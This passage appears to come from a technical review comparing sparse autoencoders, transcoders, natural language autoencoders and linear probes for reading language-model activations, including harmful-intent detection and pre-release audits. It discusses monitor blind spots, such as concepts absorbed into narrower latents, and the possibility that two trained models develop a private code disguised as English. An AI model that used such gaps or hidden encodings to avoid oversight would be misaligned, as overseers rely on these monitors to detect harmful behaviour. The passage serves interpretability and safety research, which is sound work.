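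Jørgensen and Hansen replace the labelling model with data that people have already labelled. They use posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they predict that a post has the tag if the latent is active on more than a certain share of its tokens. They measure the match with an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most posts with the tag and few posts without it.

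Ordinary F1 depends heavily on how common a tag is. A useless latent that is active on every post would score 0.67 for a tag on half the posts, but only 0.02 for a tag on 1 per cent of them. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore rescale the false alarms as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, then keep the 50 best matches. The names are based on real data, but the method can only name a latent after an existing tag.

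### Why averages over latents can mislead

Researchers have usually judged a whole SAE by averaging the description scores of its latents, counting each latent equally. Smith and colleagues object that this hides a serious problem with JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Both tend to develop some latents that are active on a large share of all tokens, and many of these seem to have no clear meaning.

In an extreme case, an SAE could have a huge number of latents that each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, while a small number of uninterpretable latents contribute essentially everything needed to reconstruct the activation. Its average interpretability score would still be excellent if every latent counted equally.

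Invented figures show how large the gap can be. An SAE has 100,000 latents that score 0.8, each active on one token in 10,000, and another 100 that score 0.1, each active on half of all tokens. The average across all latents, counted equally, is almost exactly 0.8. But on a typical token, about 10 of the readable latents and 50 of the unreadable ones are active, so most of the active latents would make no sense to someone who looked them up.

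Weighting each latent by how often it is active gives a fairer figure:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active and $s_i$ is its score. In the example, the result is (10 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1)/60, or about 0.22. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted score alongside the equal average.

The denominator is the SAE's L0, which explains how frequent latents arise. The usual penalty depends only on the latents' total frequency, so one latent active on half of all tokens adds the same penalty as 5,000 latents each active on one token in 10,000. If a frequent latent helps with reconstruction, the penalty does not discourage it.

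Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. A latent with frequency $f$ then adds roughly $f + f^2/f_0$ to the penalty, where the researcher chooses $f_0$. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the penalty for a rare latent hardly changes, while the penalty for one active on half of all tokens rises from 0.5 to 3.

The tests used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the latents that fired very often but made reconstruction slightly worse. The weighted scores were generally as good as before or better, while the equally weighted averages showed no clear pattern.

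This may be less of an improvement than it looks, because training could lower the penalty by splitting one unreadable latent into several rarer ones that are just as unreadable. Five latents at a frequency of 0.1 would together add 1 to the penalty, compared with 3 for a single latent at 0.5. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and also note that frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret.

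### The size of public suites

SAEs are large. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, so the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 131,072 latents contain about 940 million weights for one layer, a tenth as many as the whole model. One such SAE for each of the model's 42 layers would bring the total to nearly 40 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model has. A linear probe on the same activations has 3,584 weights and an offset.

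Few research groups would want to repeat that work for every project, so public suites of trained SAEs matter a lot. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release, in 2024, contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents and the texts that activate them, lists many later suites. Alibaba has released Qwen Scope for its Qwen models, and outside researchers have trained SAEs for newer open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

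A published SAE may be a poor fit for the text someone wants to study. DeepMind trained its original SAEs for Gemma's chat model on ordinary training text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues tried to improve on these SAEs for detecting harmful intent, and found that fine-tuning an existing SAE on real conversations worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. They recommend fine-tuning, which is easier.

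### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE represents the contents of an activation at one place in the model. It gives no account of how the model computed them. A transcoder addresses this by reconstructing a layer's output from its input. Its usual subject is the MLP part of the layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u) - \hat y(u) \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $u$ is the MLP's input vector and $\hat y(u)$ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output. Each latent's encoder direction detects something in the input, and its decoder direction adds something to the output.

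Transcoders let researchers trace a computation from layer to layer. Because the model adds each MLP's output to the residual stream, an early latent contributes directly to the reading of a later one. Ignoring the model's rescaling steps, this contribution is the early latent's strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. If the strength is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, the early latent adds 1 to the later reading. Researchers call a network of such connections a circuit. However, a transcoder may learn to imitate the MLP's output using a different computation from the MLP's own.

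A crosscoder reconstructs several activations at once from a single shared code. Each layer $\ell$ has its own encoder weights and decoder directions, and training minimises the total error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell(z) \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

If each layer has its own SAE, a concept that persists from layer 10 to layer 20 would probably appear as a different latent in each SAE, and someone would have to match those latents up. A crosscoder can represent the concept as one latent with a direction for each layer.

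The activations can also come from two models reading the same text, such as a model before and after its chat training. If a latent's direction vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the latent may represent something only the first model uses. Researchers studying what training changed can start with those latents.

### Natural language autoencoders

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all produce numbered latents that still have to be named. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that encodes activations as ordinary text instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model, the activation verbalizer, to turn an activation into a description, and another, the activation reconstructor, to turn the description back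 into an activation.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's usual vector. The verbalizer then generates a description one token at a time. The reconstructor takes this description as input, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

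Training unmodified copies was unstable because the verbalizer had never received a mid-layer activation as input, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a related task. They cut passages off at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise each passage up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

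The fraction of variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. It is 0 if the autoencoder always guesses the average activation and 1 if it matches every activation perfectly. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. After the training on summaries, the fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

In the main stage of training, which uses no summaries, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions that led to smaller errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the true activation as its target. This stage raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

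The reconstruction goal doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two models could develop a private code that looked like English. Training limits this by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor probably got most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the words.

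But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The training goal may explain this pattern. Naming a specific Korean chronicle, even the wrong one, could lead the reconstructor to roughly the right region of activation space. Results from deleting claims one at a time fit this explanation. Removing true claims damaged reconstruction most, and removing false but relevant claims did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The effect was too noisy to test any single claim. These checks also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can look up. Auditors want to use claims about what the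 model is planning or suspects, which are much harder to check.

One experiment tested such a claim while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model would use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, but this is still decent evidence that the description had picked up something the model used.

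Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computation to run. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. An SAE needs only one pass through its encoder for each activation. For now, natural language autoencoders are suited to studying a few suspicious passages closely, and Anthropic has used them this way in audits before releasing models.

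### Whether the neurons are already readable

All of these tools are based on the assumption that a model's own parts are too tangled to read directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, had helped to popularise this view, but he disputed it on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

According to the passages quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". His preliminary estimate is that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

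Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an older image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as expected if he is right.

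For most of the remaining mixtures, he proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and later also to related ones. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then also to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could start a general reading of a model from its neurons. They would still have to name the neurons, but they wouldn't have to train an SAE, and there would be no reconstruction error because the neurons are the parts that the model computes with. He goes further and argues that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. This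 argument supports untargeted reading in general, even though it would make SAEs less necessary.

One OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still seem to him to have more than one meaning.

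The headline figures depend heavily on the definition. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error, about 4 percentage points, is too small to explain the difference. Better tools and a more generous standard could both have contributed, but the figures alone don't show how much each did. The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is even harder to interpret because the two figures come from different models, and thezvi warns against reading it as a like-for-like improvement.

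The prediction test for SAE latents would help here. If the description of the "iy" neuron mentions only those letters, readers won't be able to predict that the neuron responds to "do it yourself". A description that lists every branch may predict well, but it begins to look like a list of several meanings. Scoring neurons and latents from the same model this way would be more informative than arguing about whether a given neuron has one function.

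Other evidence supports part of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and traced circuits using neurons directly. That makes neurons practical to work with, but sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported that some neurons in the middle layers of language models seemed to be devoted to one property, such as whether a text is Python code. It also found much more superposition in the first quarter of the layers, so a single percentage for a whole model could hide large differences between layers. However, Jørgensen and Hansen cite 2025 measurements by Fereidouni and colleagues in which SAE latents had more consistent meanings than individual neurons.

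Nanda also objects that, even if the labels were right, knowing a neuron's main function wouldn't reveal everything the model does with it. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something different when it is active alongside others, so a readable list of neurons or SAE latents doesn't guarantee a complete account of the model's behaviour.

The claim is also about neurons, which sit inside the MLPs. Most of the probes and SAEs in this comparison read the residual stream, where individual entries have no special role. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as fairly sparse and already tractable, but he expects researchers to need a different tool for the residual stream and another for attention.

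## Why training for reconstruction can lose the wanted concept

An SAE computes its latents from the activation and nothing else. Any classifier that takes latents as its input is therefore also a classifier of activations, with the encoder $E$ as its first step:

$$g(z) = g(E(h))$$

With unlimited labelled data, no classifier on a sparse autoencoder's latents can beat the best classifier on the activations, because a classifier on the activations could include the encoder as its first step.

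This argument holds when the classifiers can take any form, but it can fail if both must be linear. Suppose an activation has a single entry, and the concept is present whenever that entry is above 1 or below −1. No linear probe on the entry can separate the two classes. If an SAE had one latent for each extreme, a linear probe on the latents could separate them, because the sum of the two latents' strengths would be positive exactly when the concept is present. A small neural network could also separate the classes using the raw entry. So if a linear probe does better on latents, the SAE has made existing information easier to use without adding any.

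An SAE could help when labels are scarce or the test data differ from the training data, as is often the case in practice. With only 50 labelled prompts, a huge number of directions would classify all 50 correctly, but if one latent already tracks the concept, the builder only has to pick that latent and a threshold. This helps mainly if the SAE's dictionary contains something close to the wanted concept, which the training objective does not guarantee.

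### What a latent is worth in training

A simplified model shows when a latent for a concept lowers the training loss. It assumes that every concept has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and it leaves out noise and the decoder's offset. A concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and on those tokens it adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation.

Because the directions are at right angles, each concept contributes separately to the squared error. Without a latent for the concept, the SAE misses a vector of length $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, which adds $pa^2$ to the average squared error. With a latent, that error disappears, but the latent is active on the same tokens and adds $p\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. The net gain is

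$$pa^2 - p\lambda = p(a^2 - \lambda)$$

Here are three invented concepts with $\lambda = 1$.

| Concept | Share of tokens, $p$ | Strength, $a$ | Gain from a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.05 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0024 |
| Weak | any | 0.8 | −0.36$p$ |

The rare concept is stronger than the common one, but a latent for it lowers the loss only about 1/300 as much. That latent would still be worth including in a dictionary with unlimited room. When room is limited, the best dictionary contains the concepts that lower the loss most, which may not include the rare one. Even a faint concept with a strength of 1.05 would have a larger gain, 0.0051, if it appeared on one token in 20.

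The SAE never learns a latent for the weak concept, however common the concept is, because each time the latent was active, it would remove 0.64 of squared error but add 1 to the penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it still leaves out a weak concept on any token that has $k$ stronger ones.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, make a similar argument without the sparsity penalty. They define a concept's energy as the average squared length of what it adds to activations, which is $pa^2$ for a concept that is either on or off. If the concepts are uncorrelated, the reconstruction loss is

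$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the energy of concept $j$ and $C_j$ is the share of it that the SAE captures. Capturing an extra tenth of a high-energy concept lowers the loss more than capturing an extra tenth of a low-energy one.

Zehavi and colleagues want to make a model forget one author while it keeps everything else it knows, so the wanted concept is very narrow. In a Qwen model, they found the three directions along which activations for background text varied most and removed them from the activations for text about the target authors. The three background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions in what remained. What remained was not purely about those authors, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it was far larger than the ratio for a random split of the same data. Zehavi and colleagues call their argument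 a stylised account of the training incentive and don't claim that a trained SAE can never learn a low-energy concept.

### Why a probe can still find the concept

A probe is not rewarded for explaining the rest of the activation. How well it can detect a concept depends on the concept's strength relative to the noise along its direction. If that noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a probe along the concept's direction has

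$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the weak concept shifts the score by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. The rare concept shifts it by 25 standard deviations, so the probe makes almost no mistakes. The frequency $p$ doesn't appear in the formula because whoever builds the probe collects the examples and can make half of them positive, even if the concept appears on one token in 10,000 of ordinary text.

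The probe's advantage depends on the noise being small. With $\sigma = 0.8$, the probe's AUROC for the weak concept falls to 0.76. In a real model, the noise would include everything else that varies along the direction, such as overlapping concepts. The advantage is greatest for concepts that are small in the activation but have little noise along their direction.

One way to test this account is to whiten the activations before training the SAE. Whitening rescales them to vary by the same amount in every direction, so a concept's size relative to the usual variation matters more than its absolute size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites 2025 work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, even though it made reconstruction worse. We would expect this result if absolute size were part of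 the problem.

### Missing concepts and unsuitable training text

Researchers can check directly whether a dictionary is incomplete by comparing it with a larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

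Many of the inserted latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Others improved it by adding information the smaller SAE had missed entirely. The decoder directions of these new latents tended to have a cosine similarity below about 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues also cite earlier work by Templeton in which a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller SAE didn't represent.

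This fits the simplified model, in which rare concepts get latents only once the dictionary has room for them. But a larger dictionary adds missing concepts and also divides and recombines the ones that the smaller dictionary already had.

The other way to help a rare concept is to train the SAE on text where the concept is more common. In the simplified model, increasing the rare concept's frequency from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises its gain from 0.0024 to 0.24. The weak concept would still get no latent, because its gain is negative at every frequency. The weak concept would need a lower $\lambda$, which would also let many other latents become active.

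Smith and colleagues got disappointing results from their SAEs on harmful intent, and one of the first explanations they considered was that the training text was unsuitable, since it included none of the chat model's replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations improved the best single latent considerably, but it still did worse than a linear probe. They then added the labelled prompts to the fine-tuning text, which should have made harmful requests much more common, and saw no significant further improvement. Resetting some of the latents to let them learn something new made no clear difference either. The measurements were noisy, but these results are some evidence that the rarity of harmful requests in the training text was not the main obstacle.

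### Splitting and composition

A dictionary can also contain a concept in an inconvenient form. In feature splitting, one latent in a smaller SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, which split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

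Splitting greatly weakens a detector that uses a single latent. Suppose a concept splits into three latents, each active on a different third of the positive examples and on no negative examples. If ties count as half, each latent has an AUROC of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.67. A classifier that used all three would have an AUROC of 1.

Splitting is fairly harmless if someone can find all the latents that a concept was split into. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one Gemma Scope latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Using both latents instead of one clearly improved a classifier for the letter. They point out that separate latents may even be more useful, depending on the question.

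Larger dictionaries also merge concepts, for the same reason that the earlier example produced a latent for French legal text. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an SAE that has one latent for each combination of three colours and three shapes, so someone looking for "blue" would need three latents, one for each shape.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether real latents are combinations of simpler concepts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The paper concludes that there is unlikely to be one correct dictionary size and recommends trying several for each task.

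### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent still exists and appears to work. Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another. For example, every pig is a mammal, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes how an SAE might learn one latent for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs.

Chanin and colleagues use the word "short", which starts with S. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for the word "short", so the activation at this token contains $u + v$. There are two ways to rebuild it exactly:

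- One latent has the direction $u$ and another has the direction $v$. Both are active, at a price of $2\lambda$.
- The "short" latent has the direction $u + v$ and the "starts with S" latent stays silent. The price is $\lambda$.

Both options leave no error, so training favours the cheaper one. The latent for "short" has absorbed the general concept.

In one experiment, researchers trained a four-latent SAE on artificial activations made from four known concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific concept could appear only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific latent's direction became a mixture of the two.

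The same thing happened in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

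Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than switching off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe. These results are strong evidence that the "short" latent carried the spelling information the model was using.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent accounts for most of the effect. *SAEBench* adds a way to detect partial absorption, where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the general concept.

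In one set of tests, no SAE latent identified the first letters of words as well as a linear probe did. In SAEs with few active latents, the latents for letters tended to be seldom wrong but to miss many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they tended to miss fewer words but to be wrong more often.

For a safety monitor, the pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. If latents for harmful requests behaved like those for spelling, a general latent might activate on most harmful requests but miss every request about poisons, because a narrower latent activated on those instead. Someone who read only the examples that activate the general latent would not notice the gap. The evidence so far comes from spelling, though, where the hierarchy is unusually strict.

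### Very large activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values, called massive activations, at a few tokens, often including the first. They seem to help attention by giving it a token to focus on when no other token is more relevant, but they carry little information about the text.

In the simplified model, capturing a direction with strength 300 on one token in 128 would reduce the training loss by about 700, compared with 0.75 for the common concept. Delisle and Tan also measured an extreme imbalance in ten models. In the middle layers, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

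This makes the usual measure of reconstruction quality misleading. Suppose one direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, and an SAE rebuilds it perfectly but captures only half of everything else. The SAE explains 99.5 per cent of the variance, although it has lost half of what distinguishes one ordinary text from another. In general, if the dominant direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly,

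$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the dominant direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

The SAEs Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained. Some of the energy gap Zehavi and colleagues measured may have the same cause, since their background directions also came from a Qwen model.

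Massive activations also use up latents. The SAEs could have 64 active latents per token. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of these pointed at least partly along the dominant direction, which left almost none to represent the token's content.

One latent is enough to represent a single direction, but TopK training doesn't favour that solution. For example, the vector (10, 0) equals 10 × (1, 0), but it also equals 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6). Both reconstructions are perfect, and TopK doesn't penalise the size of the strengths. An L1 penalty would be lower for the single latent, because the strengths add up to 10 instead of 12.5.

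Which of these solutions the SAE learns depends on random details of the training run. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in an SAE retrained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing one latent of a cancelling pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which would explain why such latents look so important. Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity.

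Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. This reduced the error on everything else by 33.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models. But the average accuracy of classifiers built on 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model, across four tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

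Massive activations are therefore a serious problem for judging SAEs and choosing important latents, but probably a minor one for detecting concepts. They also probably don't explain DeepMind's results on harmful intent. The two Gemma 2 models had the least dominant first components of the ten models, and in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was only slightly larger than the reported error.

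### What a probe loses on reconstructions

Smith and colleagues measured the loss directly for harmful intent. They trained one linear probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them, then compared the scores. For any direction $w$,

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat h + w \cdot e$$

so the second probe does worse if useful information was in the reconstruction error $e$.

| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on new prompts of the same kind | Loss out of distribution |
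|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The scores are presumably AUROCs, the measure Smith and colleagues report for the linear probe. If so, the out-of-distribution score fell from 0.999 for the probe on activations to about 0.951 for the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions. Given a positive and a negative example, the first probe ranked about one pair in 1,000 wrongly, and the second about one in 20.

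The loss in this comparison must come from information that the reconstruction leaves out or distorts, as happens when a concept is missing from the dictionary or too weak to activate its latent. A linear probe on reconstructions can use every active latent, so it can recombine a concept that was split across several. Absorption also does the probe little harm, because the specific latent adds the general direction back.

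An SAE's reconstruction can leave out enough of the activation to lose the wanted concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised squared error of 0.21 for a smaller Gemma Scope SAE on the same model and layer, so roughly a fifth of the activation was missing by that measure. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the activation, which means the error isn't just random noise.

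The loss is probably so small on familiar prompts because many cues separate the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data, so losing some of them hardly matters. On prompts with new jailbreaks, fewer cues still work, and the reconstruction may have lost some of those. Alternatively, the SAE may reconstruct unusual prompts less accurately. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. Fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss, so unsuitable training text accounts for a fairly small part of it.

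### Whether harmful intent is a single concept

The SAE may be only part of the cause. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent, as their datasets define it, may not be a simple function of a few of the model's own concepts. The linear probe might combine many of them. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for harmful intent, and a classifier limited to a few latents would do badly.

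Suppose 100 independent concepts each shift by 0.3 standard deviations when a request is harmful. A probe that adds up $n$ of them separates harmful from harmless requests by $0.3\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. Its AUROC is 0.98 with all 100 concepts, 0.83 with 20, and 0.68 with 5.

Harmful intent is probably not spread this evenly, since classifiers with five or more latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe in the DeepMind tests. A less even mixture could still explain why a single latent did poorly, but not why linear probes did worse on reconstructions than on the original activations. If a dictionary reproduced the activations exactly, a linear probe on the reconstructions could use any mixture that a probe on the activations could.

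Smith and colleagues list three other possibilities: the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, it may lack some of them, or it may represent spurious cues just as well as the real ones. They guess that several of the four explanations are partly right. Better SAEs could fix distorted or missing concepts, but they wouldn't help if the labels don't match the model's concepts.

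Sam Marks made a more general objection in the discussion under their post. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, classifiers on a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which may be false however good the SAE is.

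The question-mark problem shows how he could be right. A perfect dictionary could have one latent for danger and another for instructions rather than questions. If every harmful prompt in the training data activates both latents and every harmless prompt activates neither, there is no basis for choosing between them when a classifier is limited to one. On new data where half of each group are instructions, the classifier scores 1 if it uses the danger latent and 0.5 if it uses the instruction latent, or 0.75 on average. A regularised probe that weights both latents equally scores 0.875, because it always keeps some of the true signal, which the sparse classifier may lose entirely.

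Neel Nanda replied that a method meant to be useful should still do well on a task people care about. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes, but he thought a clear gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad. His reply gives a fair reason not to use SAE latents as a harm detector, but it doesn't answer Marks's point about what caused the gap.

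The drop in performance on reconstructions is better evidence about the SAEs themselves, because it doesn't depend on whether sparse classifiers generalise well. Marks accepted that people who had expected better reconstruction should think less of SAEs specifically. He also thought a fairer test of interpretability would let people use what they know about the latents, for example by excluding the instruction latent before training the classifier.

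## Detecting a known concept: the head-to-head tests

DeepMind's harmful-intent study covers one concept in one model, and SAEs might do better elsewhere. Working in parallel, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They hoped to find that classifiers work better on readable latents than on raw activations, at least when the data are poor. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the results, the two lead researchers admit they really wanted SAEs to win.

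### 113 tasks and five ordinary classifiers

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and kept the last token's activation from layer 20, the layer where ordinary probes did best. They trained on up to 1,024 examples per task and tested on an average of 1,945 new ones.

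They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they picked the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those. They used $k = 16$ for probes that people could read and $k = 128$ for accuracy. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents.

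A preliminary comparison had guided those choices. Probes did better with more latents and on SAEs with a higher L0, but dictionary size hardly mattered. The researchers acknowledge that they used test scores for this comparison, a slight leak that would have helped the SAE probes if it had any effect.

Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score can easily make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. The practitioner first chooses among the five ordinary classifiers by their scores on validation data (examples held back from training), then chooses again with the SAE probes added to the options. The change in the chosen method's test AUROC measures how much the SAE probes add to the ordinary classifiers.

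With ample, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options.

An extra option can do harm because validation scores are noisy. Suppose an ordinary probe has a true AUROC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.89, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The SAE probe will get the higher validation score about 36 per cent of the time, and a practitioner who then chooses it ends up with a true AUROC that is 0.01 lower. Adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that a worse probe will score highest by chance.

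That could make the rule unfair to SAEs, so the researchers also compared average test scores without selecting by validation score. The SAE probes still scored lower. The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets there.

The researchers also tested eight SAE designs, released between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Later designs detected concepts slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Builders had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity over the same period, so better reconstruction had not clearly produced better detectors.

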